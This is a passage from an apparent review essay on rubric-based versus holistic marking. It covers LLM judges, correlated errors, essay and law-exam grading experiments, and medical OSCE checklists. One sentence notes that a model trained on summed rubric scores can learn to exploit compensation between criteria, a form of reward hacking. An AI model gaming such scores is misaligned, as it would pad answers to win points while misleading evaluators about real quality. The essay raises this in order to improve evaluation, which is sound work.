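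The best-known cause of correlated errors is the halo effect, in which a marker's general impression pulls the scores on separate criteria towards it. A marker who likes Reply A's warmth will give it the benefit of the doubt on the other criteria too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on human ratings going back to Thorndike in 1920 as a reason to have automated judges score one criterion at a time.

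Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested that advice on Brazilian practice essays with five sub-scores each. Six cheap automated judges scored all five in one call, and then each in a separate call. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality, the median correlation remaining between the sub-scores was 0.31 with one call and 0.16 with separate calls. If we treat those figures as r, the error variance of the mean falls from 45% to 33% of a single criterion's. It would be 20% if the errors were independent. The test was exploratory, and the remaining correlations depend heavily on the model used to account for quality. For the same human raters, Sunkavalli got values of 0.00 to 0.26 with one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 with another.

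Unequal weights also make the total noisier, because it depends more on fewer verdicts. If the verdicts' errors are independent and equally variable, the sum of the squared shares of the weights gives the total's error variance as a fraction of a single verdict's. For the father's rubric (3, 2, 2, 2 and 1) that is 0.22, only slightly more than the 0.20 for five equal criteria. For four criteria weighted 5, 2, 2 and 1 it is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

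Averaging does not cancel errors that all go in the same direction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports on an automated judge that credited 10.4% of the elements absent from answers but rejected only 0.1% of those present. A longer checklist would not correct that leniency. According to the paper, clustered errors can also raise Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability statistic based on how strongly the items in a test correlate. A halo can therefore raise the reported reliability even as it makes the scores worse.

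The formula compares ten criteria with one, which is different from comparing a rubric with an overall judgement, because a marker who gives one overall mark may also have considered ten things about the reply. Experiments are needed to find out whether people combine ten things well in their heads.

### Averaging markers

Developers and examiners can also reduce error by keeping the overall mark and hiring more markers. If one marker's reliability is ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k markers:

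kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

It works because the variation from true scores stays the same while independent errors shrink to 1/k of their variance.

In the classic example, Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour question into the contracts exams of 16 law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, reports that there were 17 professors and that they had no scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grade and 0.96 for the mean of all the professors' grades.

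The formula gives 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 0.96, and 16 markers give the same figure to two decimals. The match mainly confirms the arithmetic, since researchers usually calculate both figures from the same analysis of variance. The more useful result for planning an exam is that three such professors would reach 0.81 and seven would reach 0.91.

The 0.96 means that another panel of similar professors would rank the answers in nearly the same way. That agreement includes any tastes the professors shared. Their average grade correlated 0.56 with the length of an answer and 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. The correlation with length may be partly legitimate, because a long answer has room for more law. A follow-up study, *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970), found that high grades went with writing about major issues rather than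 minor ones and arguing both sides. Handwriting is harder to justify as a basis for grades, and adding more professors who like neat handwriting would not remove its influence.

Where a reference answer exists, researchers can measure how much error the markers share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models label how pairs of sentences relate logically, and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of k judges whose errors correlate at r is equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent judges, which is the reciprocal of the earlier error formula. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best model alone. Labelling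 sentences is very different from judging advice, but the same calculation would apply to a panel scoring Reply A if there were trustworthy scores for comparison.

Averaging repeated calls to one automated judge helps even less. Sunkavalli found that most of the essay judges were already consistent after a single call, and that averaging made scores more stable but not as accurate as a trained human's.

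### Missing criteria put a ceiling on validity

The first problem with a fixed list is that it omits things. Suppose the quality of a reply is the sum of two independent parts, one that the rubric covers and one that it doesn't, and the covered part accounts for 70% of the variation in quality. Even a marker who never makes a mistake can measure only the covered part, so the rubric score's correlation with quality can't exceed √0.70, or 0.84. If the marking has a reliability of 0.80, the limit drops to √(0.70 × 0.80), or 0.75.

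Suppose an overall marker considers everything but is as unreliable as one of the law professors. If the professors' shared view is the true quality (a generous assumption), one professor's marks correlate with it at √0.58, or 0.76, which is lower than the correlation for the perfectly applied rubric. But two professors have a combined reliability of 0.73, and their average mark correlates with quality at 0.86, which is higher than any number of people using the rubric could achieve. So under these assumptions, the rubric is better for a single marker and overall judgement is better for a panel.

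The result depends on the 70% figure, which nobody knows for a real rubric, and on the two parts being independent, which they usually aren't. Someone who thinks to ask about the father's wishes will often also think about who would be with him during the day. If the two parts correlate at 0.5, with their separate variances still in the ratio 70 to 30, the ceiling rises from 0.84 to 0.92. This correlation may explain why short rubrics often work better than you would expect from what they leave out. It also means they will work less well on replies by people who have seen the rubric and write only what it rewards.

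*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tries to measure the gaps. It starts from a weighted list of what a task should test and compares those weights with how the rubric distributes its own weight across the list. A large mismatch means that the rubric neglects something on the list. The measure can't detect what the list itself leaves out, so if the list didn't mention the new blood-pressure tablet, a rubric that ignored the tablet would look complete.

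### Points that make up for each other

Adding up also lets a strong score on one criterion compensate for a weak score on another, as Sadler objected. Suppose the writer of the father's rubric learns about the tablet and now gives 5 points for advising a medical review of it, 2 for the father's wishes, 2 for the job and marriage, and 1 for a trial stay.

| Reply | Review (5) | Wishes (2) | Job and marriage (2) | Trial stay (1) | Score |
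|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Reply A | Not met | Met | Met | Met | 0.50 |
| Reply D | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | 0.50 |
| Reply B | Met | Met | Not met | Met | 0.80 |

The improved Reply A misses only the vital criterion and D meets only the vital one, yet they get the same score.

The writer could raise the weight of the vital criterion to 6, which puts D ahead by 0.55 to 0.45. The vital criterion has to outweigh all the others added together if every reply that meets it is to beat every reply that misses it. Only one criterion in a rubric can have a weight like that, so no set of weights will work if the father's wishes are vital too.

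As an alternative, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting the criteria into a few groups and awarding a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the medical review and the father's wishes form one group worth 7 points, B keeps its 0.80 and the improved A falls to 0.30. But D falls to 0 because it doesn't ask what the father wants, even though it meets the vital criterion.

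All-or-nothing groups also give up some of the benefit of averaging. Suppose a marker recognises a met criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. A response that deserves the points for a group of two criteria will get them 81% of the time, and for a group of four only 66%. So grouping makes most sense for a few vital criteria that markers can judge reliably.

Compensation is easy to find in rubrics that developers use. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, in a test on 300 clinical cases, deleting the key recommendation from an answer lowered its summed score by only 0.9 points. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, and a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. A model trained on such a score can learn to exploit this compensation.

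Nagl describes a less clear-cut case from a Polish examination for a procurement appeals board. The examiners failed three judgments written by language models for fundamental legal errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An automated judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points. We can't tell from the totals whether the automated judge overlooked the errors or noticed them and let other points outweigh them. A rule that fails any judgment with such an error would help only if the automated judge noticed the errors.

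### Counting one quality twice

When two criteria overlap, a response can earn credit twice for the same content. Under the original rubric, if the marker accepts B's trial stay both as a reversible step and as an alternative to moving the father in, one sentence earns three points. That is as many as a response earns for taking up what the father wants, although nobody decided that a trial stay should count that much.

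Mistakes can also count twice. Nagl explains that German examination law prohibits this. If a student makes a mistake early in a case and then reasons correctly from it, the examiner may not deduct points again for later steps that are wrong only because of that mistake. A plain sum cannot represent this rule. Lv and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Chen and colleagues, similarly object that a flat weighted sum treats every criterion as an independent contribution even when one is a prerequisite for another.

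Reply D runs into a similar difficulty. If the doctor's review of the tablet ends the falls, the woman may never need advice about a trial stay. If the marker keeps that criterion in the denominator, D loses a point for a reasonable omission. If the marker removes every criterion that doesn't yet apply, a two-sentence reply could earn full marks. Nagl raises the same problem for legal answers that reach a defensible conclusion early, and leaves the examiner to set a rule.

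It's hard to measure overlap from scores alone. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria intended to be distinct, but the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts by AI agents. The paper concludes that the rubric probably measures two or three things. However, a halo effect would also produce such correlations, and so would agents that are good or bad at everything. The paper also found that each criterion still affected some decisions about whether to accept the work, so deleting the correlated ones would have lost information.

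### Rules against experts

Research on how well people combine information in their heads began with a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. It compares two methods, which Grove and Meehl define in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the facts of a case, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the conclusion. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical method.

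*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on health and behaviour. Rules were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' judgement. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the choice made little difference. The pattern was the same however experienced the experts were.

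Rubric writers rarely have the data to calculate weights, so the most relevant work for them is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Dawes predicted how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using only a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's earlier college. The predictions correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings when the three measures had equal weights, compared with 0.38 when the weights were fitted to data and checked on new cases. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty ratings, although that figure is very imprecise because it rests on only 23 students.

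Equal weights can do better than fitted weights because fitted weights pick up accidents in the sample. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better. On the father's original rubric, equal weights don't change the scores. A meets two of five criteria and still scores 0.40, while B meets three or four and still scores 0.60 or 0.80. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that a rubric writer should spend less time on whether a criterion deserves two points or three and more on whether it belongs on the list. Equal weights won't help when a criterion is vital, because they make it easier for other criteria to compensate for failing it.

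Dawes thought people were good at choosing what to look for and recognising it, but bad at combining what they found. In one study he cites, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. In other studies, formulas built to imitate judges' past judgements usually predicted better than the judges themselves, probably because a formula applies a judge's policy the same way every time.

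### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in MIT Sloan Management Review, proposes a compromise. The people making a decision choose six or seven attributes in advance, discuss and score each one separately, and only then make an overall judgement with the scores in front of them. Kahneman said in an interview published by the NZ Herald that the aim is "basically to delay intuition". The method is borrowed from structured job interviews, where the interviewer rates several traits before making a final evaluation. Kahneman and Sibony later presented it with Cass Sunstein, in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, as a way to reduce noise, their word for unwanted variation between judgements.

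A marker who worked this way would score Reply A row by row, and notice that it never asks about the father's wishes, before judging its overall quality. The marker could then still fail the improved A for its medical advice or credit D for its one insight, which adding up the row scores would not allow.

Dawes's research gives little support for that last step, because he found that people are bad at combining separate pieces of information into a judgement. Letting the final judgement depart freely from the scores makes the marking inconsistent again, but if it has to follow them, the marker might as well add them up. The sensible test is to record both the sum and the final judgement, and have other people examine the replies where the two disagree, without knowing which method gave which result.

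### What prediction can show about quality

Most of these studies had an outcome to check against, such as survival or later grades. The advice about the father has no outcome that would settle which reply was better. Dawes argued that a simple sum was still reasonable when nobody could measure the outcome, provided people knew which factors mattered and in which direction. His argument goes beyond the evidence, and it assumes that more of each factor is always better, which isn't true of a trial stay for a father who doesn't want to come.

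In many of the studies, both the expert and the formula also worked from information that was already numerical. With a rubric, most of the work is producing the numbers, because someone has to decide whether Reply A "deals with the falls" before there is anything to add. So the research supports using a rule to combine verdicts, but it can't show that the verdicts cover what matters in the reply.

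Dawes's result isn't evidence against overall judgement in general, either, because the outcome he predicted was itself an overall judgement. Between 1 and 20 teachers rated each student, with a median of five, and they rated only students they felt comfortable rating. The formula predicted the teachers' later ratings better than a committee working from application files did.

The law school study shows that a rule can predict grades without judging the answers. A combination of each student's admission test score and the length of the answer correlated 0.68 with the professors' average grade. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single professor would correlate about 0.74 with the average of the others. The rule therefore predicted the average grade almost as well as a single professor would, even though it ignored the legal arguments.

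## Experiments with human markers

The averaging formulas require estimates of how much markers disagree and how strongly their errors are correlated. Researchers have gathered evidence on both by having groups of people mark the same essays, exam scripts, talks and operations, with and without written criteria.

### Fifty-three readers and no criteria

One of the largest of these experiments came from the Educational Testing Service, an American producer of admissions tests. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers gave them no criteria, because the aim was to see how educated people grade without guidance.

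Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

The count of different grades makes the disagreement between readers look worse than it is, because any large group will include a few extreme readers. Suppose each reader's grades had a standard deviation of 2. With a correlation of 0.31 between readers, the grades for a single paper would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √0.69, or about 1.7, and the highest and lowest of 53 such grades would typically be about seven points apart. The correlation therefore contains nearly all the information that the count does, and it doesn't depend on how many readers took part.

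The correlation is still very low. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take nine of these readers, compared with three of the law professors in the 1968 study.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found five, which they called schools of thought, and used the readers' written comments to work out what each group valued. One group gave most weight to ideas, and the others to organisation, wording, mechanics (grammar, punctuation and spelling) and "flavour", meaning an interesting personal style. The readers' professions explained little of these differences. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

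Readers from two of these schools could both mark Reply A and Reply B carefully and still rank them in opposite orders. A reader who values flavour would probably prefer A for its warmth, and one who values ideas would prefer B for its point about the tablet.

Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or to the preferences of individual readers. Schools of thought explained most of the remaining systematic disagreement, which is a smaller share of the total. A rubric could resolve the differences between schools by telling everyone how much each quality counts. To make two readers agree, it also has to make each reader more careful or replace preferences that no one else shares.

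Diederich later turned the five schools into an analytic scale. Haswell's *Paul B. Diederich?* dates it to 1966. The scale had separate scores for ideas, organisation, wording and flavour, and several more for mechanics. Ideas and organisation counted double. A reader who cared only about spelling still had to score ideas, and could no longer decide how much that score counted.

Giving ideas double weight settled the argument between the schools of readers by decree, as a choice about what students should learn. The 1961 study had shown that some readers put ideas first and others put mechanics first, but it couldn't show that the first group was right. Diederich and colleagues had said they wanted to reveal the differences of opinion that exist when nobody controls the grading, not to achieve unanimity.

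### One rating or five

A much lighter intervention is to keep the markers untrained and simply ask for several ratings in place of one. The US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, refused to do this with grant proposals on the ground that nobody had tested it on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, set out to supply the test. (Dawes is the same Robyn Dawes who defended adding things up with equal weights.)

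People attending scientific conventions rated talks with either a single overall rating or a separate rating on each of five criteria. In four of the six sessions, the separate ratings produced higher agreement between raters, and three of those differences were statistically significant. The difference was also significant across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters, separate ratings again produced higher agreement, but the difference could have been due to chance.

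This is roughly the gain we would expect from averaging when a halo effect links the five ratings. It also takes little work, since nobody has to write descriptions of good and bad talks.

Arkes and colleagues also report that the separate ratings had a smaller variance in 35 of 43 comparisons. This is weaker evidence, because an average of five numbers usually varies less than a single number, and raters who put everything near the middle of the scale would produce a small variance even if they couldn't tell a good talk from a bad one. The reliability figures avoid this problem because they compare the disagreement between raters with the differences between talks.

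Neither experiment shows which talks were good. If the audience overrated confident speakers, five ratings would probably have reflected that mistake more consistently than one.

### What a marking scheme adds

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby's 2007 review of 75 studies is the standard one on whether a full rubric makes marking more consistent. According to Nagl, they concluded that rubrics raise agreement between markers, especially when the rubrics are analytic and task-specific and come with exemplars or training. They also concluded that a rubric does not by itself make judgements valid.

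The condition about exemplars and training makes the main result hard to interpret. If an examination board introduces a rubric, shows its markers ten sample essays, and has them discuss their scores for a day, any rise in agreement may come from the rubric, the essays or the discussion. Nagl also cites research on law marking in which shared criteria did not produce consistent marks without moderation (markers comparing their marks and resolving differences). So in some settings the discussion may account for most of the improvement in agreement.

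*KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* ("AI support and raw-point schemes"; Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the points scheme fairly well. It used a mock exam in administrative law at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Martin Heidebach, who ran the course, marked all the scripts and picked 16 that covered the range of grades. Fourteen paid markers then graded the same 16 scripts.

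All 14 markers had an outline of the solution. Eight also received a scheme that gave points for each part of the solution, and a table for converting the total into a grade. The other six marked in the traditional way, by comparing the script with the outline and deciding on a grade. The markers did not know they had been divided into two groups. German law grades run from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark.

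| | Six markers without the scheme | Eight markers with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest grade for a script | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| Largest gap for any script | 11 | 6 |
| Average standard deviation for a script | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Gap between the strictest and most lenient marker's average | 3.00 | 1.94 |

The averages don't show how much the marking scheme matters to an individual student. For one script, the eight markers with the scheme all gave 2 or 3 points, a clear fail. The six without it gave grades from 0 to 6, so whether that student passed would have depended on who marked the script.

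The comparison is slightly biased against the scheme, because the highest and lowest marks from a group of eight will usually be further apart than those from an equally consistent group of six. In an earlier German study by Hufeld, the average gap without a points scheme was 6.47, but each script had 15 or 16 markers, so the larger gap doesn't show that those markers were less consistent than the six in Munich.

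We estimate from the published means and variances that the reliability of a single marker was about 0.65 without the scheme and 0.90 with it. Both figures are higher than they would be for an ordinary batch of exams, because Heidebach chose scripts that differed widely in quality. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the project would have needed to average the marks of about five markers without the scheme to match the reliability of one marker with it. At the project's rate of 8 euros a script, five markers would cost 40 euros per script, compared with 8 euros for one marker plus the cost of writing the scheme.

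The markers with the scheme agreed without keeping their marks near the middle of the range. On average, they gave the weakest script 1.25 and the best 14.75, compared with 2.17 and 13.33 from the other group.

Since both groups knew the solution, the scheme probably helped by showing markers how much each part of it was worth. Officially, a grade between 4 and 6 means work that still meets average requirements despite its faults. Strecker and colleagues point out that markers also disagree about which mistakes should fail a script outright. Some won't forgive imprecise citation of statutes, for instance, while others hardly mind. A points scheme replaces many of these individual decisions with one that all markers share, much as Diederich's scale did.

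The scheme had a larger effect on the five scripts that averaged below the pass mark, where it reduced the average gap from 4.4 points to 1.2. On the other eleven, the average gap works out at about 5.6 points without the scheme and 3.7 with it.

The table that converts points to grades may explain some of that difference. Strecker and colleagues discuss a table that sets the pass mark at 40% of the available points. Each grade below a pass covers ten percentage points, while each grade above it covers only about four. If two markers differ by ten percentage points, their grades will differ by one on a failing script but by more than two on a good script. The table would therefore bring markers' grades closer together on weak scripts even if the scheme had not made their judgements of those scripts any more alike.

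Fourteen people is also a small sample. One erratic marker among the six could widen the gap on every script, and the experiment can't show how often another six would include such a marker. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.013, but it treated the scripts as the sample and the markers as fixed. The researchers don't call the difference significant, because they had not checked whether the data met the test's assumptions.

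Strecker and colleagues show that the scheme led to more uniform grading, but not that it led to "more objective" grading, as they conclude. The study's closest thing to a correct grade is Heidebach's own. On average, the group with the scheme was 0.73 points away from it, compared with 1.18 for the group without. But Heidebach had used the scheme too, so we would expect the group with the scheme to be closer to his grade.

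Heidebach, who taught the course, gave one script 10 points. The markers without the scheme gave it an average of 6.83, and the eight markers with the scheme gave it an average of 5.63. Heidebach and those eight used the same scheme, yet his grade was good and theirs was mediocre. He may have seen merit that they missed, or he may have been generous. The averages and the gaps can't show which, so somebody would have to examine the legal argument in the script.

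### Does the type of rubric matter?

The Munich experiment compared marking with a scheme to marking without one. There is much less evidence about which kind of rubric to choose.

Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, studied undergraduate essays over four years. Two assessors marked each essay independently. They had holistic descriptions of quality for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62. In both groups, the assessors gave each essay an overall score and a score built up from parts.

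The two scores did not differ significantly for either experienced or inexperienced assessors. Experienced assessors' scores were closer to the essay's final grade. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick conclude that experience matters more than the rubric.

I would put less weight on this than the title suggests. An assessor who has just decided that an essay deserves 62 is unlikely to add up its parts and report 50. Sadler described markers who adjust the parts to fit their overall impression, and asking one person for both scores lets them do this. Testing the difference between the methods would require different people to use each one, or the same people to mark the essay again after they had forgotten it.

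The final grade is also a doubtful standard for judging the assessors. If it came partly from their own marks, and colleagues gave more weight to the experienced assessor's mark, then experienced assessors would be close to the final grade however well they marked. They may also have taught the course for longer or helped to decide what a good essay looks like, so their advantage could come from knowing the department's taste. That would fit Wiliam's account of a standard that markers learn from one another, though it would not show that the department's taste was sound.

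A larger body of research does not resolve the question either. *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* (Ellison, 2026) examined 63 studies of university rubrics to see whether some types work better than others. Ellison described each rubric by 14 features from education researcher Phillip Dawson's framework, such as whether it is task-specific, whether students see it, who wrote it, and how the scores combine into a grade.

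Only 39 of the studies described their rubric in enough detail for Ellison to compare them on 14 features. Just five rubrics had the most common choice on every feature. It is hard to tell which designs work if a quarter or more of the published studies do not describe what they tested and the rest tested very different things.

Markers combined separate scores on 32 of the 39 rubrics and gave a single holistic score on 2. No study that Ellison could classify had kept its rubric secret from students. Exemplars were among the conditions that Jonsson and Svingby had identified, but 29 of the rubrics had none. The literature therefore allows almost no comparison on several of the choices that a rubric writer faces.

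Ellison looked for a feature that all the successful studies shared, found none, and concluded that success depends more on a rubric's teaching purpose than on its structure. That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a shared feature. If analytic rubrics succeeded in nine cases out of ten and holistic ones in one out of ten, the successes would still include both types, even though the choice between them mattered a great deal. Testing whether structure matters requires comparing successes with failures, and far fewer studies of failed rubrics are published.

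Her evidence that rubrics make marking consistent also comes largely from what staff and students reported. Markers who fill in a grid may feel more consistent without agreeing any more closely with other markers. One experiment like the one in Munich is therefore stronger evidence on this point than many favourable opinions.

### Checklists in clinical examinations

None of the studies so far has an independent measure of quality. Medical schools come closer, because they can test people at different career stages. If a scoring method gives practising doctors lower marks than students, either the doctors' skills have declined or the method is flawed.

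Many medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through a series of stations and perform a task at each, such as taking a history from an actor playing a patient. An examiner watches and scores them. One common instrument is a checklist of specific actions, each marked as done or not done. Another is a global rating, in which the examiner judges how well the candidate performed on a more general scale.

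Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared checklists with global ratings in 1998, using 53 surgical trainees who were one to six years out of medical school. The trainees performed operative procedures on models at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked at each station. One completed a checklist for that procedure and then a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

Candidates' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than their checklist scores, and distinguished better between junior and senior trainees. Completing the checklist first did not improve an examiner's global rating. This is some evidence against the idea behind Kahneman's structured method, that scoring the parts first improves the judgement of the whole.

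The name "global" is misleading, because the surgeons' scale was close to an analytic rubric with general criteria. It had several items, such as how gently the candidate handled tissue and whether any movement was wasted, with descriptions of different levels. The experiment therefore supports using general criteria instead of specific ones more than it supports using unaided judgement instead of a rubric. The markers were also qualified surgeons, who knew what wasted movement looks like. Medical students might have marked better with the checklist than with the scale.

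A closer test of pure overall judgement would use a single rating from examiners who had not seen a checklist. *The risks of thoroughness* describes such a test in an examination of 96 medical students. Examiners scored 39 of the students with detailed checklists and gave the other 57 only one overall rating per station. This design stops the checklist from influencing the rating, but any difference between the two sets of scores could come from a difference between the two groups of students.

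In a 1999 study, Brian Hodges and colleagues tested 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors. Each person interviewed two actors for 15 minutes, and an examiner completed both a checklist of content and a global rating of how the person conducted the interview. The practising doctors did significantly better than the trainees and the students on the global rating, but significantly worse on the checklist.

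The examiners in this experiment made their criteria public and then applied them, as Popham had wanted, and the most experienced people came last.

### Why an expert may skip steps

Suppose an OSCE station has an actor playing the 81-year-old father, who has come to see a doctor about his falls. The checklist has ten items. The candidate gets points for asking when he fell, whether he hit his head, whether his medicines have changed and whether he feels dizzy when he stands up, and for measuring his blood pressure lying down and standing. The other five items are asking about his eyesight, rugs and lighting, alcohol, shoes, and how he manages at home.

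A student works through the ten-item list from memory. She asks about nine of the items, hears that the patient started a new tablet, writes it down and moves on to his shoes, but never measures his blood pressure. A specialist in old age asks when he fell and whether he hit his head, hears about the tablet, asks about dizziness, and measures his blood pressure, which drops sharply when he stands. The specialist has probably found the cause, yet she scores five points out of ten, against nine for the student who missed it.

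The checklist gives a point for each question, regardless of how much the answer is likely to change the diagnosis. A beginner needs to ask many questions because she doesn't yet know which ones will matter. An expert uses each answer to decide what to ask next, and stops when further answers would make little difference. A list of separate actions has no item for this ability to form a view of the problem as a whole, though *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* (2017) notes that accounts of professional skill often include it.

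Other explanations are less flattering. Students train for OSCEs and know that an examiner can only tick what they hear, so they ask every question aloud. A practising doctor may not have taken such an exam for twenty years. An experienced interviewer might also say "tell me about a normal day" and learn about the rugs, the alcohol and the shoes without asking about any of them, and a strict examiner would then leave three boxes empty.

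No doctor should skip certain steps. If the specialist had forgotten to ask about a blow to the head, her efficiency would not have excused the omission. So a low score shows a fault in the checklist only if the missing steps were unnecessary, and someone has to review those steps to find out. A checklist of steps that no competent doctor would skip could work well for deciding who is safe to practise, even if it is useless for telling a good doctor from an excellent one.

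Hodges and colleagues tested the idea that experts need fewer questions by asking everyone for a diagnosis two minutes into the interview and again at the end. If experts recognise the problem early, the practising doctors should have been ahead at two minutes. Accuracy improved in all three groups, but the groups did not differ significantly.

The diagnosis result is the most important detail in the study because it weakens the usual conclusion that the checklist ranked people wrongly. Diagnosis was the only measure that did not depend on an examiner's opinion of the interview, and it did not show that the practising doctors were better, though with 14 people in a group the study could have missed a moderate difference. The usual conclusion therefore rests on the assumption that experience makes doctors better at this task, and on global ratings from examiners who could probably see which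 candidates were older and more at ease.

The two instruments also measured different things. The checklist recorded what the candidate asked about, while the global rating assessed how the candidate conducted the interview. A doctor could do worse on the checklist and better on the global rating without either instrument being faulty. To compare the formats fairly, the examiners would have needed a checklist and an overall rating that measured the same thing.

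One practical way to fix the problem behind the specialist's five out of ten is for the rubric to give credit for what a step achieves rather than for the step itself, for example with the criterion "identifies the tablet as a likely cause of the falls". This would reward the specialist and also Reply D, whose two sentences earned almost nothing for coverage but gave the most important advice. However, the rubric writer must then know the answer, which is possible for a scripted patient but often impossible for open-ended advice.

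### Later evidence on checklists

Early studies damaged the reputation of checklists, and later work has partly restored it. In 2015 Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that had used both checklists and global ratings to assess health professionals in simulated tasks, about half of them surgical. Agreement between examiners was almost the same, with a pooled reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. The review also found that checklists distinguished between levels of training better than earlier work had suggested.

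The scores from the two instruments had a pooled correlation of 0.76. If the examiners' errors on the two instruments were independent, the instruments' reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.78 would limit the correlation to about √(0.81 × 0.78), or 0.79, even if both measured exactly the same skill. The observed correlation is close to that limit, so the two seem to put candidates in nearly the same order. The main reservation is that where one examiner completes both instruments, a general impression will affect both scores and raise the correlation.

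Global ratings kept one clear advantage over checklists in their consistency across stations, with a pooled reliability of 0.80 compared with 0.69. This could mean that they measure a general competence that candidates show at every station, whereas a checklist measures knowledge of one procedure. It could also mean that examiners at every station like a confident manner. Such a shared preference can explain the consistency even where each station has a different examiner, although one examiner's halo effect can't.

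An organiser may choose between a checklist and a global scale by how much work each requires. Ilgen and colleagues point out that each task needs its own checklist, while the same global scale can be used for many tasks.

The gap between the formats can disappear when both are well made. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* tested the two on simulated pediatric emergencies, and every rater scored every candidate on every case. Agreement between raters was above 0.9 with both instruments. Scores on both showed a small but statistically significant rise with the candidates' level of training, with no sign of the reversal that Hodges and colleagues had found.

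The global scale in that study was "anchored", meaning that it had written descriptions of its levels. In teachers' terms, both instruments were closer to rubrics than to unaided marks. The paper attributes their good performance to careful design and rater training, which raises the same difficulty as the research on essays. Raters who have trained together might agree closely using almost any form, so a study in which every rater was trained cannot show how much the form contributed.

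## How markers use criteria in practice

Most of the experiments so far compare the scores markers give when they use different forms. They don't show how the markers used the forms, and a marker can complete a rubric without having used it to reach the grade. To find out how markers use them, some researchers have listened to markers at work or interviewed them about their marking.

### Grades first, criteria afterwards

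In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each graded two essays or similar assignments by their own students. Half taught on teacher-training courses, and the rest taught subjects such as history and business studies.

The lecturers judged each piece as a whole rather than criterion by criterion. A high proportion did not use the written criteria. Those who did mostly turned to them after making a decision, to refine, check or justify it.

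A marker who has already chosen a grade can use the rubric to check it or to justify it. Suppose the marker who gave Reply A 7 out of 10 then opens the rubric. If she is checking, she notices that Reply A omits the father's wishes and lowers the mark. If she is justifying, she decides that talking to the husband counts as considering the family's wishes, and awards the three points. The 7 then appears to come from the rubric even though she chose it beforehand, so it matters a great deal how often markers justify rather than check.

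The lecturers also compared students with one another, although published criteria are supposed to make that unnecessary. Bloxham, in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, quotes a tutor who had given two pieces 62 and 58. The tutor was considering raising the first to 63 or 64 and lowering the second to 56, so that the gap matched the written comments.

Thinking aloud might change how people mark. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr cite a 2004 experiment by Lane and Schooler in which thinking aloud made people worse at recognising deep similarities between stories and drew their attention to surface features. However, *Using thinking aloud to investigate judgements about A level standards*, from Cambridge Assessment, reports an interim finding that it made little difference to examining judges' decisions. Even when thinking aloud doesn't change a decision, what markers say may not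 describe accurately how they reached it. For example, some of the lecturers may have known the criteria so well that they applied them without mentioning them.

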